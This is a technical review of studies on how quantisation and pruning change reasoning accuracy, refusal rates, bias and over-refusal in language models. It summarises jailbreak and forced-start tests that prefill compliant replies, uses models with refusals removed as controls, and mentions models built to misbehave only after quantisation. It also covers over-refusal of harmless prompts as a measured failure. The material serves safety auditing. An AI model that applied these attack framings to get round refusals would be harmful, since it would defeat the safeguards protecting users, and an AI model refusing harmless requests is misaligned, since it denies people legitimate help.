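Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so rounding errors have many chances to affect the result. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested seven such models in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025). The table gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The Qwen and Llama models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and QwQ did so through reinforcement learning. The 8-bit column is for models with quantised weights, activations and cache, while the other columns are for models with only the weights quantised.

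| Model | Original | 8-bit, all parts | 4-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.7% | 48.3% | 47.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 63.3% | 64.2% | 62.2% | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 74.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 71.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 8B | 59.7% | 59.6% | 56.3% | 46.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 70B | 74.1% | 74.4% | 71.5% | 66.9% | 64.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 72.8% | 75.8% |

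The 8-bit copies show no measurable loss, and neither do some 4-bit copies, including the GPTQ copy of QwQ-32B, which scored 77.9%. At 3 bits every model lost accuracy. Larger models usually lost less, but Llama 70B lost more than Qwen 32B, so the model family matters too. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) summarises these results as a significant loss at 4 bits. This is true of copies with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, where the smallest Qwen model lost 10 points, but not of most copies with only 4-bit weights. The survey also cites work in which pruned models collapsed at moderate sparsity while quantised ones kept most of their reasoning ability.

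The loss was much larger on harder problems. The 3-bit AWQ copy of QwQ-32B lost 0.4 points on both GSM8K, a set of school problems, and MATH-500, a mixed set of competition problems. On 120 problems from AIME, a harder competition, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.3%. Harder problems also need longer solutions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. If each step of a solution had a 99.9% chance of staying correct after compression, about 98% of 20-step solutions would stay correct, but only about 82% of 200-step ones. The same small error rate per step could therefore produce both results without any special damage to advanced mathematics.

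Some disagreements about which quantisation method is better come from differences in calibration text. When Liu and colleagues calibrated 3-bit copies of the smallest Qwen model on Wikipedia, the GPTQ copy scored 28.3% and the AWQ copy 32.8%. When they used worked mathematics solutions instead, GPTQ scored higher, with 38.1% against 34.6% for AWQ.

Bit width largely explains why studies also seem to disagree about whether compressed models reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues report that they generally don't, except at very low precision and mainly in small models. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found large increases at those settings. On MATH-500, the 3-bit AWQ copy of the smallest Qwen model wrote an average of 23,400 tokens, against the original's 5,200, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. The GPTQ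 copy wrote 6,800 tokens and scored 71.6%. With 4-bit weights, length and accuracy stayed close to the original's.

Lotfi and colleagues then used a language model to classify the wrong answers, after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. The original model made 72 errors on 500 problems, and in 19 of them it had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. The AWQ copy made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. Abandoned correct answers account for 120 of the 193 additional errors.

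The next-token probabilities suggest why. The copy differed most from the original at words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. The original was already uncertain at the positions that changed most. When Lotfi and colleagues made 50 such words less likely, abandoned answers fell by up to 58% and accuracy rose by up to 14.2 points, whereas penalising random words had no consistent effect. So much of the loss in this model is a failure to stop at a correct answer. Lotfi and colleagues sorted errors only for the smallest model, and larger models degraded less. The 14B Qwen model lost 4 points on average with 3-bit AWQ.

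### No fixed order

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, compared mathematics, programming and question answering in twelve models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They either deleted 30% of the weights by magnitude or rounded the weights to 4 bits, then measured how much less probable the correct solutions became. The order in which the three abilities suffered varied between model series, and the size of the change at the same setting differed by a factor of about 100 across models.

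In a closer study of Pythia models, the losses in mathematics and programming rose along the same curve as pruning increased. Question answering followed no common curve and even improved at some levels of pruning. Rounding had more regular effects. With one scale for each row of a matrix, losses were large at 3 bits and small at 4 bits or more.

These results are evidence against any universal ranking of fragile abilities, but each ability had only 64 test items per model, so small differences between abilities are unreliable. Cheng and colleagues also used a form of likelihood scoring, measuring the probability that the models assigned to given solutions. Song's MMLU results suggest that a test requiring the models to write their own solutions would find larger losses and perhaps a different order.

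## Audits of refusal, bias and other safety behaviour

Tests of trivia, mathematics and retrieval contain almost no prompts that a model should refuse. A safety audit therefore gives the original model and its compressed copies the same sensitive prompts, labels every reply and compares how often each label occurs.

Audits commonly use three kinds of prompt. Harmful requests test whether the compressed model still refuses. Harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to shoot a portrait in poor light, test for over-refusal. Questions about people from different social groups test for bias. BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided, such as which of two people, one young and one old, struggled with a computer. The correct answer to these is always that one can't tell.

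Everything except the compression should stay the same, including the sampling settings, the program and the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's). The template is easy to overlook, but Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) point out in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* that departing from the one used in training can itself make a model produce unsafe text.

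An audit tests the finished compressed model directly, so it can be done without a theory of how damage spreads through the model. However, it doesn't reveal why a measure such as the refusal rate has changed, and its results hold only for prompts and settings like those tested.

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong, Duan and colleagues, found that the effects of compression differed greatly between aspects of trustworthiness such as fairness, toxicity and robustness. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), some of the models that Hong, Duan and colleagues tested were at least as trustworthy at 4 bits as before quantisation. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), by Xu, Gupta and colleagues, argued that perplexity is a poor guide to the safety of a compressed model, which might produce less openly toxic text but reinforce stereotypes more.

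### Stable text quality, fewer refusals

Developers often check that a quantised copy still writes well and assume that it is also still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 model-format pairs, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Six pairs are baselines, and the other 45 are compressed copies: 34 in GGUF formats, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ.

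Each pair received about 735 quality prompts, including summarisation, programming and creative writing tasks. One of the quality scores, BERTScore, measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text. The safety set consisted of 468 prompts, made up of harmful requests, jailbreaks (requests reworded to get round a refusal), BBQ questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

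Kadadekar calls a copy a hidden-danger case if its quality score falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
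| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth copy, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, narrowly failed to meet the definition because its quality score fell by 2.1 points. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B declined in quality and also refused less often, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

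All the refusal changes are multiples of 1/220, so each rate was apparently measured on 220 prompts. If so, the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B refused 150 fewer prompts than its baseline, and the smallest drop in the table is 27 refusals. Random switching between refusing and complying is unlikely to explain even the smallest drop, because if a quarter of the 220 replies switched in random directions, the net change would typically be about 7.

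Kadadekar also correlated quality scores with safety scores within each model. For all 36 pairs of scores, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Six correlations of pure noise would have mixed signs 97% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, a dependable proxy for safety should have produced the same sign in every model, and no quality score did so with any safety score.

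### Results by format

The next table shows how many copies would fail Kadadekar's full set of safety checks. The last column gives the largest change in refusal rate for any copy in each format, with refusals judged by a language model.

| Format | Copies | Hidden-danger cases | Rejected | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
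| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

The most precise copy served as the baseline when no 16-bit result was available, which would explain why only four Q8_0 copies appear. No copy at Q5_K_M or above failed, but Kadadekar still recommends testing copies at these levels. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest format with a fairly good record rather than as a safe one.

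AWQ and GPTQ did far worse than Q4_K_M, although all three store most weights in about 4 bits. Differences in software may explain part of the gap. The GGUF copies, including Q4_K_M, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in separate programs that may format prompts or end replies differently. BERTScore also rose by more than 8 points for both 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which suggests that something besides precision changed, since rounding rarely improves a model that much. Running the uncompressed model in each program would show how much of the loss comes from the software.

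The two tables also differ in the size of the changes they report. By the model judge's count, no GPTQ copy changed by more than 51.4 points, so the loss of 68.2 points must have been counted another way, evidently by searching for typical refusal phrases. By the judge's count, the Q3_K_S copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost at most 8.2 points and would not qualify as a hidden-danger case.

### Warning signs inside the model and in its wording

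Testing for refusals takes time, so Kadadekar looked for a quicker warning sign in the six uncompressed models and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply was no different in the hidden-danger copies, and changes in its confidence were also uninformative. Kadadekar also compared the residual-stream direction associated with refusing in each copy with the same direction in the original model. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

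The last probe measured rounding errors in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These errors were 1.39 times as large as those in other neurons, but the difference was just as large in copies that kept their refusals as in copies that lost them. None of the four probes explains why some copies lost their refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) studies this question using matched perturbations.

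The wording of refusals was more informative. An aligned model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases. In copies that refused less often, the remaining refusals were longer and their openings more varied. Kadadekar combined changes in four measures into one score: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the openings were distributed, and the average length. The score rescales each change to between 0 and 1 and weights it by how strongly it correlated with lost refusals.

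With a cutoff of 0.10, the score flagged 22 of the 45 compressed copies, including all nine hidden-danger cases and the near miss. However, Kadadekar chose the weights and the cutoff using these same 45 copies. Refitting the weights without each copy in turn gave the same result, but the features and the cutoff stayed fixed, so overfitting remains a risk. One feature alone, the share of distinct openings, flagged nine of those ten copies. Flagging all ten is also compatible with a true detection rate of only 72%. The score has limited practical benefit because it requires replies to harmful prompts from both models, and anyone who has those can count the refusals.

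Kadadekar's results cover models of up to 7 billion parameters, single English prompts and fixed sampling settings. All the judges were language models, and no human checked the labels.

### No method is safest for every model

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found smaller losses at 4 bits. They built a test of 1,067 difficult prompts from an existing set of questions. They had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model would be to decline each question, kept those whose estimates averaged above 50%, and removed poor questions by hand. The table gives the share of replies classified as safe by Gemma 2 27B. QUIK leaves the most important parts of each matrix unrounded, while QuIP# and AQLM round several weights together to the nearest entry in a codebook.

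| Copy | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

Among the 4-bit methods, QUIK was the safest for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits. A revised version of the paper extends the comparison to 66 quantised variants, made with four post-training methods and two that involve training. Again, no single method was consistently best.

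Five linguists also rated replies from some of the Llama copies. They judged 90.6% of the original's replies safe, 90.8% of the QUIK copy's and 78.8% of the 2-bit QuIP# copy's. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% in the original to 13.5% in the QuIP# copy, which accounts for about half of the drop in safe replies. Most of the rest came from gibberish and repetition, which Kharinaev and colleagues count as neither safe nor unsafe.

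Prasad and Pal (2026) report even more reassuring results in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and used six language models to judge about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy complied with harmful requests no more often than the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantisation. The success rate of attacks on it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

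By contrast, Kadadekar would reject four of five AWQ copies. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference, since Kadadekar's largest losses were in small models, whose refusals may have had narrower margins. The measures also differ, and a refusal rate can fall further than a safety rate because a reply that gives only a general warning is safe but may not count as a refusal.

Other audits have not settled how compression affects safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantisation method it tested made models less safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also found losses, which were larger in languages other than English. Pruning can weaken refusals at low sparsity. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), deleting the smallest 10% of Llama-3.2-1B's weights eroded 9% of its refusals,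 and deleting 20% eroded 14%.

Rounding the key-value cache has a similar effect even if the weights stay at full precision. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by four bits between model families, so no single cache setting was safe for all of them.

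### Sampling temperature

Most chat programs divide the model's scores by a number called the temperature, $T$, apply the softmax and draw a token at random from the resulting distribution. At $T=0$ they always pick the most likely token.

Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and the model refuses 90% of the time at $T=1$. It then refuses 98.8% of the time at $T=0.5$ and every time at $T=0$. A user who asks ten times at $T=1$ has a 65% chance of at least one compliant reply, but an audit at $T=0$ with one reply per prompt would report a 100% refusal rate. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes the same effect in real models, where refusals that hold at $T=0$ weaken as the temperature rises.

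Even without compression, a model can refuse a prompt in one run and comply in another. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four uncompressed models 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Prasad and Pal found that up to 53% of decisions were unstable at $T=1$ for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little.

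Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantisation and temperature worsen each other's effects. Their interaction index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, meaning that the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. This suggests that for a well-aligned model run at a high temperature, the temperature is a greater risk than 4-bit weights. Auditors working at $T>0$ should sample several replies per prompt from both the original and the compressed model, or they will mistake ordinary randomness for an effect of compression.

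### How to count a refusal

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". This method wrongly counts a refusal when a model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, and it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases. Compression makes missed refusals more likely, since Kadadekar found that the copies with the largest losses also worded their refusals less predictably. Part of an apparent loss of refusals may therefore be a change of phrasing. For Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, the refusal rates from phrase matching and from the model judge differed by 65 percentage points.

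A judge that reads the whole reply avoids some of these mistakes but makes others. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies from Kadadekar's study and agreed with the first judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of them. Agreement was 91.1% on harmful requests and 73.8% on questions about misconceptions. Sonnet more often flagged harmful content that came with disclaimers. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten hidden-danger and near-miss cases changed category, but two language models can make the same mistakes. In the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, the model judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time. The human labellers agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

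Small error rates matter when the behaviour is rare. If $p$ is the true share of compliant replies, $s$ the share of them that the judge catches and $f$ the share of refusals that it wrongly labels as compliance, the reported rate is

$$\hat p = s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.02$, an original model that complies 1% of the time appears to comply 2.9% of the time, and a copy that complies 3% of the time appears to comply 4.6% of the time. The reported rate rises by only about 60% when the true rate triples.

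Multiple-choice safety tests don't need judges, but they measure whether a model can identify the safe option, which evidently doesn't require a tendency to refuse. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other developers had deliberately removed that tendency. It averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the same as the normal model. On the 1,067 open questions, 63.3% of its replies were safe, compared with 93.1% for the normal model.

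An audit also needs to measure refusals on harmless prompts, because the refusal rate on harmful prompts can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything. *Silent Alarm* notes that compression can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, and that some benchmarks test for excessive refusal using harmless prompts with harmful-sounding words. Kadadekar counts a model as over-refusing when refusals rise by at least 5 points and quality falls by at least 5 points. This criterion would miss a compressed model that still writes well but refuses legitimate questions.

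### Bias after quantisation

Hua and colleagues ran the largest of these bias audits, testing ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and five quantised copies of each. The 13 datasets contain about 85,000 questions. Nine datasets have fixed options, which they scored by likelihood, averaging the probabilities over each option's tokens. For the other four, the model writes a reply, and Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, labels it.

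Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased on datasets where the overall bias score did not change significantly. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were significant, and these were about equally likely to be increases or decreases. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether quantisation makes models more biased.

The highest flip rate comes from FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations, where small differences can build up and the classifier may label two similar replies differently. On BBQ and another test with fixed options, 13% to 14% of responses flipped. For two of the written tests, Hua and colleagues found that many of the replies Llama Guard flagged were not biased, and they advise caution about the flip rates on those tests.

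As with exam questions, the model's uncertainty predicted which answers would change. On most datasets, confident answers flipped less than 2% of the time and uncertain ones 10% to 20%. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantising them, more of their answers flipped, which supports a causal link between uncertainty and flipping. Copies with 4-bit weights changed 4 to 6 times as many answers as 8-bit copies. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

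Flips in opposite directions may also affect different social groups. Quantisation increased bias by up to 18.6% for some groups and reduced it by up to 14.1% for others, and the affected groups varied unpredictably between model families. The overall score can therefore stay the same while bias increases for some groups.

### Bias after pruning

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned copies of three models using random pruning, magnitude pruning and Wanda, then asked each copy 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times. Each question offers a stereotypical answer, another person and "can't tell", so a model guessing at random picks the stereotypical answer a third of the time. The table shows the results for Wanda at 50% sparsity.

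| Model | Change in perplexity | Stereotypical answers, original | Stereotypical answers, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B | +3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |

Mistral's perplexity hardly changed, but its share of stereotypical answers rose by 84% in relative terms, to far above the rate expected from guessing. In the other two models, perplexity rose considerably and the share of stereotypical answers stayed flat. Bias can therefore change a lot with little change in perplexity, but at this sparsity the paper's title holds for only one of the three models.

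Stereotypical answers became more common in all three models at 70% sparsity, and Rath and Maliakkal conclude that pruned models fall back on the strongest associations in their training data. Their figures suggest a simpler explanation. The last two columns below give the stereotype's share of the answers that named a person, calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | "Can't tell", original | "Can't tell", 70% pruned | Stereotype's share, original | Stereotype's share, 70% pruned |
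|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9% | 33.7% | 92% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% | 26.5% | 71% | 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.8% | 27.0% | 74% | 52% |

The pruned models named a person far more often, but chose almost evenly between the two people. They had mostly lost the ability to recognise that the text does not contain the answer, and Gemma was close to guessing among all three options. This change is still harmful in an assistant that has to make decisions about people, but it is not an increase in prejudice.

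Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at 70% sparsity, and describe this as nearly three times the 21% that Hua and colleagues found for quantisation. The two figures are not comparable. Rath and Maliakkal count a question as newly biased if any of five replies is stereotypical, and a model that guessed independently each time would give at least one stereotypical reply to 87% of questions. Hua and colleagues compared single responses before and after quantisation, counted changes in both directions, and tested much milder compression.

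### What a clean result excludes

Audits often report that a copy failed on none of the prompts. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

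| Prompts without a failure | Failure rates excluded |
|---|---|
| 100 | above 3% |
| 400 | above 0.75% |
| 1,894 | above 0.16% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% |

A copy that passes a test of 400 harmful prompts may therefore still comply with one in 150. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce more than 6,000 harmful replies. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 400 prompts rises from 0.75% to about 0.94%.

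Comparing two low rates takes even more data. An auditor would need about 2,300 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 1% to 2%, if the two samples were independent. Pairing the two models' replies to each prompt reduces this number, but audits with a few hundred prompts can reliably detect only large changes.

The bound also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Four hundred variations on ten harmful requests provide much less information than 400 unrelated ones, and asking each prompt five times provides little information about other prompts. People who want a harmful answer will also try different wordings until one works, so their success rate can be far higher than the average for ordinary phrasing. A clean audit of the original model does not guarantee that its compressed copies will behave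 well, because someone can build a model that misbehaves only once it is quantised, as Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024.

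## Controlled perturbations: why refusal changes after compression

An audit can show that a 4-bit copy refuses less often than its original, but not why. Rounding moves each weight by a small amount. Perhaps any disturbance of this size weakens refusal, in which case the change is a property of the model. Or perhaps the change depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors that one quantiser makes. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya separated these explanations by comparing real 4-bit copies with models that contain artificial errors of the same size.

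### Two ways to start a reply

The study used three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit copies used round-to-nearest quantisation in groups of 64 weights, which takes 4.5 bits per weight in total. Each original model and its copy answered the same prompts, always picking the most likely token and stopping after 128 tokens. A larger language model then judged whether the content of each reply did what the prompt asked.

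In the forced-start test, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place. These tokens came from a version of the same model with its refusals removed. The test measures how readily a model continues a harmful reply once it has begun. It is sensitive because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, but it isn't a realistic attack on a downloaded model, whose owner can remove the refusals directly. In the free-start test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the beginning.

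### Changed labels without a changed rate

Kaya first measured how much the labels change without any important change to the model. Running the same original model twice on 100 prompts gave identical text. The 8-bit copies assigned practically the same likelihood to ordinary replies as the originals did, but in the forced-start test, only 8% of their replies matched the original's token for token for Qwen2.5-3B, 35% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B.

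The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, in both directions. The rate of harmful replies changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all within the range expected by chance. Many replies in this test are close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny disturbance can move them across it in either direction.

At 4 bits, about twice as many labels changed (18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%), which is hardly more than ordinary sampling produces. When Kaya drew tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, two runs of the original Llama differed in their labels on 18.9% of the prompts, and a run of the original differed from a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. Evidence of damage therefore has to come from the net change in the compliance rate, compared with the change for an 8-bit copy, and not from a list of prompts on which the copy newly complies.

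### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table shows the percentage-point change, from the original model to its 4-bit copy, in the share of replies that did what the prompt asked.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For Qwen3-4B, an earlier run on 200 other jailbreak prompts had shown a rise of 10 points, but the rise on the 400 new prompts was only 3.8, so a large effect in a small audit may not replicate.

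For the forced start, Kaya also labelled replies by hand, without knowing which model had produced them. These labels give a shift of +19.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Part of the gap between this estimate and the judge's comes from replies cut off at 128 tokens just after they began to comply, which Kaya tended to count as harmful and the judge did not.

The interval is wide because of how the pairs were sampled. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels. In 34 of them only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful, and in 9 only the original model's, a net difference of 25 prompts out of 562, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. Of these, 25 represent 393 prompts, so each of the 25 counts for almost 16 prompts and can move the estimate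 by 2.8 points. The human labels confirm the direction of the shift but measure its size only roughly.

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts before rounding to 4 bits and 34.8% after. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy did on 13. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change. In an exploratory comparison, the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so its lower compliance doesn't mean it is better at recognising harm. When Kaya started the replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the drop in compliance almost disappeared, so the drop seems to depend on how the model opens its reply.

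General loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts either. In all three models, the MXFP4 copy lost the most likelihood, but Qwen2.5-3B's MXFP4 copy behaved like the original in the forced-start test. Of the three main 4-bit copies, Llama's lost the least likelihood but had the largest shift.

### Errors of the same size

Quantising a weight matrix $W$ gives $W+E$, where $E$ is the rounding error (the rounded weights minus the original ones). Kaya built models with other errors in place of $E$. The four weights from the earlier rounding example (0.12, −0.07, 0.31 and −0.40) illustrate the method.

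| Version | Error added to each weight | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | −0.006, 0.013, −0.024, 0 | 0.114, −0.057, 0.286, −0.400 |
| Sign reversed | 0.006, −0.013, 0.024, 0 | 0.126, −0.083, 0.334, −0.400 |
| Shuffled | 0.013, 0, −0.006, −0.024 | 0.133, −0.070, 0.304, −0.424 |
| Gaussian | 0.010, −0.015, −0.008, 0.020 | 0.130, −0.085, 0.302, −0.380 |
| Half size | −0.003, 0.006, −0.012, 0 | 0.117, −0.064, 0.298, −0.400 |

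The reversed, shuffled and Gaussian errors have the same overall size as the real one (the square root of the sum of squares is 0.028 in each case). Shuffling changes only the order of the values within each group, while the Gaussian version replaces them with random numbers. Weights with these artificial errors don't lie on a 4-bit grid, so these models store them at 16 bits. As a check, Kaya also stored the real $W+E$ at 16 bits, and that model reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 and −10.7 points.

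The next table gives the results for the two cases with a significant shift.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
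| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random versions shifted the models in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. The real error shifted them further when it was larger. Reversing the sign of the error also reversed the sign of the estimated shifts, though neither reversed version differs significantly from the original on its own.

The half-size Llama model is a warning about quality checks. It complied 5.8 points less often, while its loss on ordinary replies rose by only 0.005, equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity. The second-order theory suggests a reason. The loss is close to a minimum, so its slope is small and the damage grows roughly with the square of the error. Training puts the refusal rate at no such minimum, so its slope remains:

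$$\Delta R\approx a\,g_R^{\top}E,\qquad \Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,a^2E^{\top}HE$$

Here $a$ scales the error, $R$ is the refusal rate and $g_R$ is its slope with respect to the weights. Halving the error should halve the change in refusal but cut the rise in loss to a quarter. For Qwen2.5-3B, halving the error left 44% of the change in refusal and 23% of the rise in loss. For Llama, it left 56% and 13%. Loss therefore becomes a worse detector of changes in refusal as errors shrink.

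Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error, but this doesn't mean that rounding errors are worse than other errors of the same size. The six random versions of Llama have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is a little under two standard deviations from their average, and another random error might cause as large a shift. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors, and six random errors are too few to tell whether rounding errors are worse.

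There are also signs that Llama itself tends to comply less often when perturbed. Compliance fell by an average of 4.8 points in the shuffled versions, almost half of the real shift. The MXFP4 copy complied 16 points less often than the original, although its errors are nearly unrelated to those of the main 4-bit copy (a cosine similarity of 0.07). A GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. If Llama had no such tendency, it would be a coincidence for so many different errors to reduce compliance, though the Gaussian versions show no tendency either way.

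### Other quantisers and a conflicting audit

Bits per weight don't determine how much compression changes refusal. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M uses 5.00 bits per weight and didn't significantly change either model's willingness to continue harmful replies. Simple rounding in groups of 32, also at 5.00 bits per weight, made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more willing. AWQ made the same model 4.8 points more willing.

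For Llama-3.2-3B, however, Kaya found no shift with AWQ, as compliance changed by +1.0 point (95% interval −3.0 to +4.8). By contrast, Kadadekar's audit reported that the refusal rate of an AWQ copy of the same model fell by 22.7 points.

These numbers measure different things. Kadadekar's figure apparently comes from phrase matching, so it may count reworded refusals and nonsense as lost refusals, whereas Kaya's judge checked whether each reply delivered what the prompt asked. All of Kaya's prompts were jailbreaks, and the original model already complied with 45% of them. Refusals of plainer requests could have weakened without showing up in this test.

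The studies also used different files and software. Kaya ran the original and the AWQ copy in the same program, while Kadadekar ran the AWQ copies in a different program from the GGUF ones. Two AWQ files of one model can contain different rounding errors if their calibration text or settings differ, and Kaya's results suggest this could be enough to change refusal. Running both files on the same prompts, in one program and with one judge, would show which difference matters. The studies agree on Q4_K_M, since no copy in that format moved by more than 3 points in Kadadekar's audit.

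Kaya's study covers only three small models, with one reply per prompt, and Kaya ran the matched errors in full for only two combinations of model and test. Kaya was also the only human labeller, and the judge was itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen family. The results show that a shift can depend on the exact errors in a file, but they give little indication of how often this happens in larger models.

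### The refusal direction

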